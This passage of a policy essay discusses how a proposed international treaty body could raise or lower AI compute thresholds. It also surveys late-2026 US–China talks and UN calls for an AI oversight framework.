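The EU procedure shows that an institution can update a compute threshold without new legislation and still let elected representatives block the change. At the threefold annual rate, the threshold would become outdated by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7 during the three to six months allowed for objections. However, the procedure is a weak precedent for a worldwide ban, because the EU has an elected parliament and a court that can annul the Commission's acts, and because crossing the EU threshold triggers duties but doesn't prohibit the model.

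### Lowering the limit and raising it

People who object to letting a treaty body change a limit usually assume that it will *lower* the limit. A lower limit imposes new obligations on states and companies, so it raises the questions about consent and domestic lawmaking most directly. A company halfway through an expensive training run might also demand compensation.

Raising the cap imposes no new obligations on states. A country that thinks the new number is too high can keep a stricter one at home, so sovereigntists have little to object to. But a domestic cap does not protect against a dangerous system trained abroad, and a state that accepted limits on itself in exchange for limits on its rivals would lose part of what it bargained for.

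The democratic objection therefore applies whether the limit is raised or lowered. For countries without an AI industry, it is stronger when the limit is raised, because their citizens would bear more risk without having a vote on it. Exemptions have the same effect, which is why an environmental group brought *NRDC v. EPA*.

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects their agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. That is true if only one of the two governments gives in to its industry. If both do, they can raise the threshold together, whatever the other parties think.

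The emergency clause has a more serious gap because its wording also allows the Director-General to raise a limit. A Director-General could decide that the ban was preventing work on urgent cyber defences and raise the limit at once. The old limit would return after thirty days, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist. Drafters should restrict the emergency power to lowering limits.

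They could go further and require more votes to raise a limit than to lower it. A minority could then keep a mistaken reduction in place. Making each reduction expire after a year unless the Council renewed it would reduce that risk, but would also give opponents of the limit another chance to block it.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are discussing AI limits in much more general terms. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. The same month, Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent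 oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how that would work.

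These talks involve the two countries that would make up Scher and colleagues' first Council, and an incident channel could give them some practice in sharing evidence. But a general promise of guardrails lets each government decide for itself what it has promised. There is no sign that the two governments have discussed a specific compute threshold or who could change it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management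 framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

A year is very little time. Baker notes that governments needed more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press them. A common testing regime may still be the most useful part of his proposal for anyone who wants a movable threshold. Without agreed evidence of what models trained with a given amount of computation can do, a treaty body could not show that a limit was out of date, and a government that disliked a new limit could dispute the need for it.
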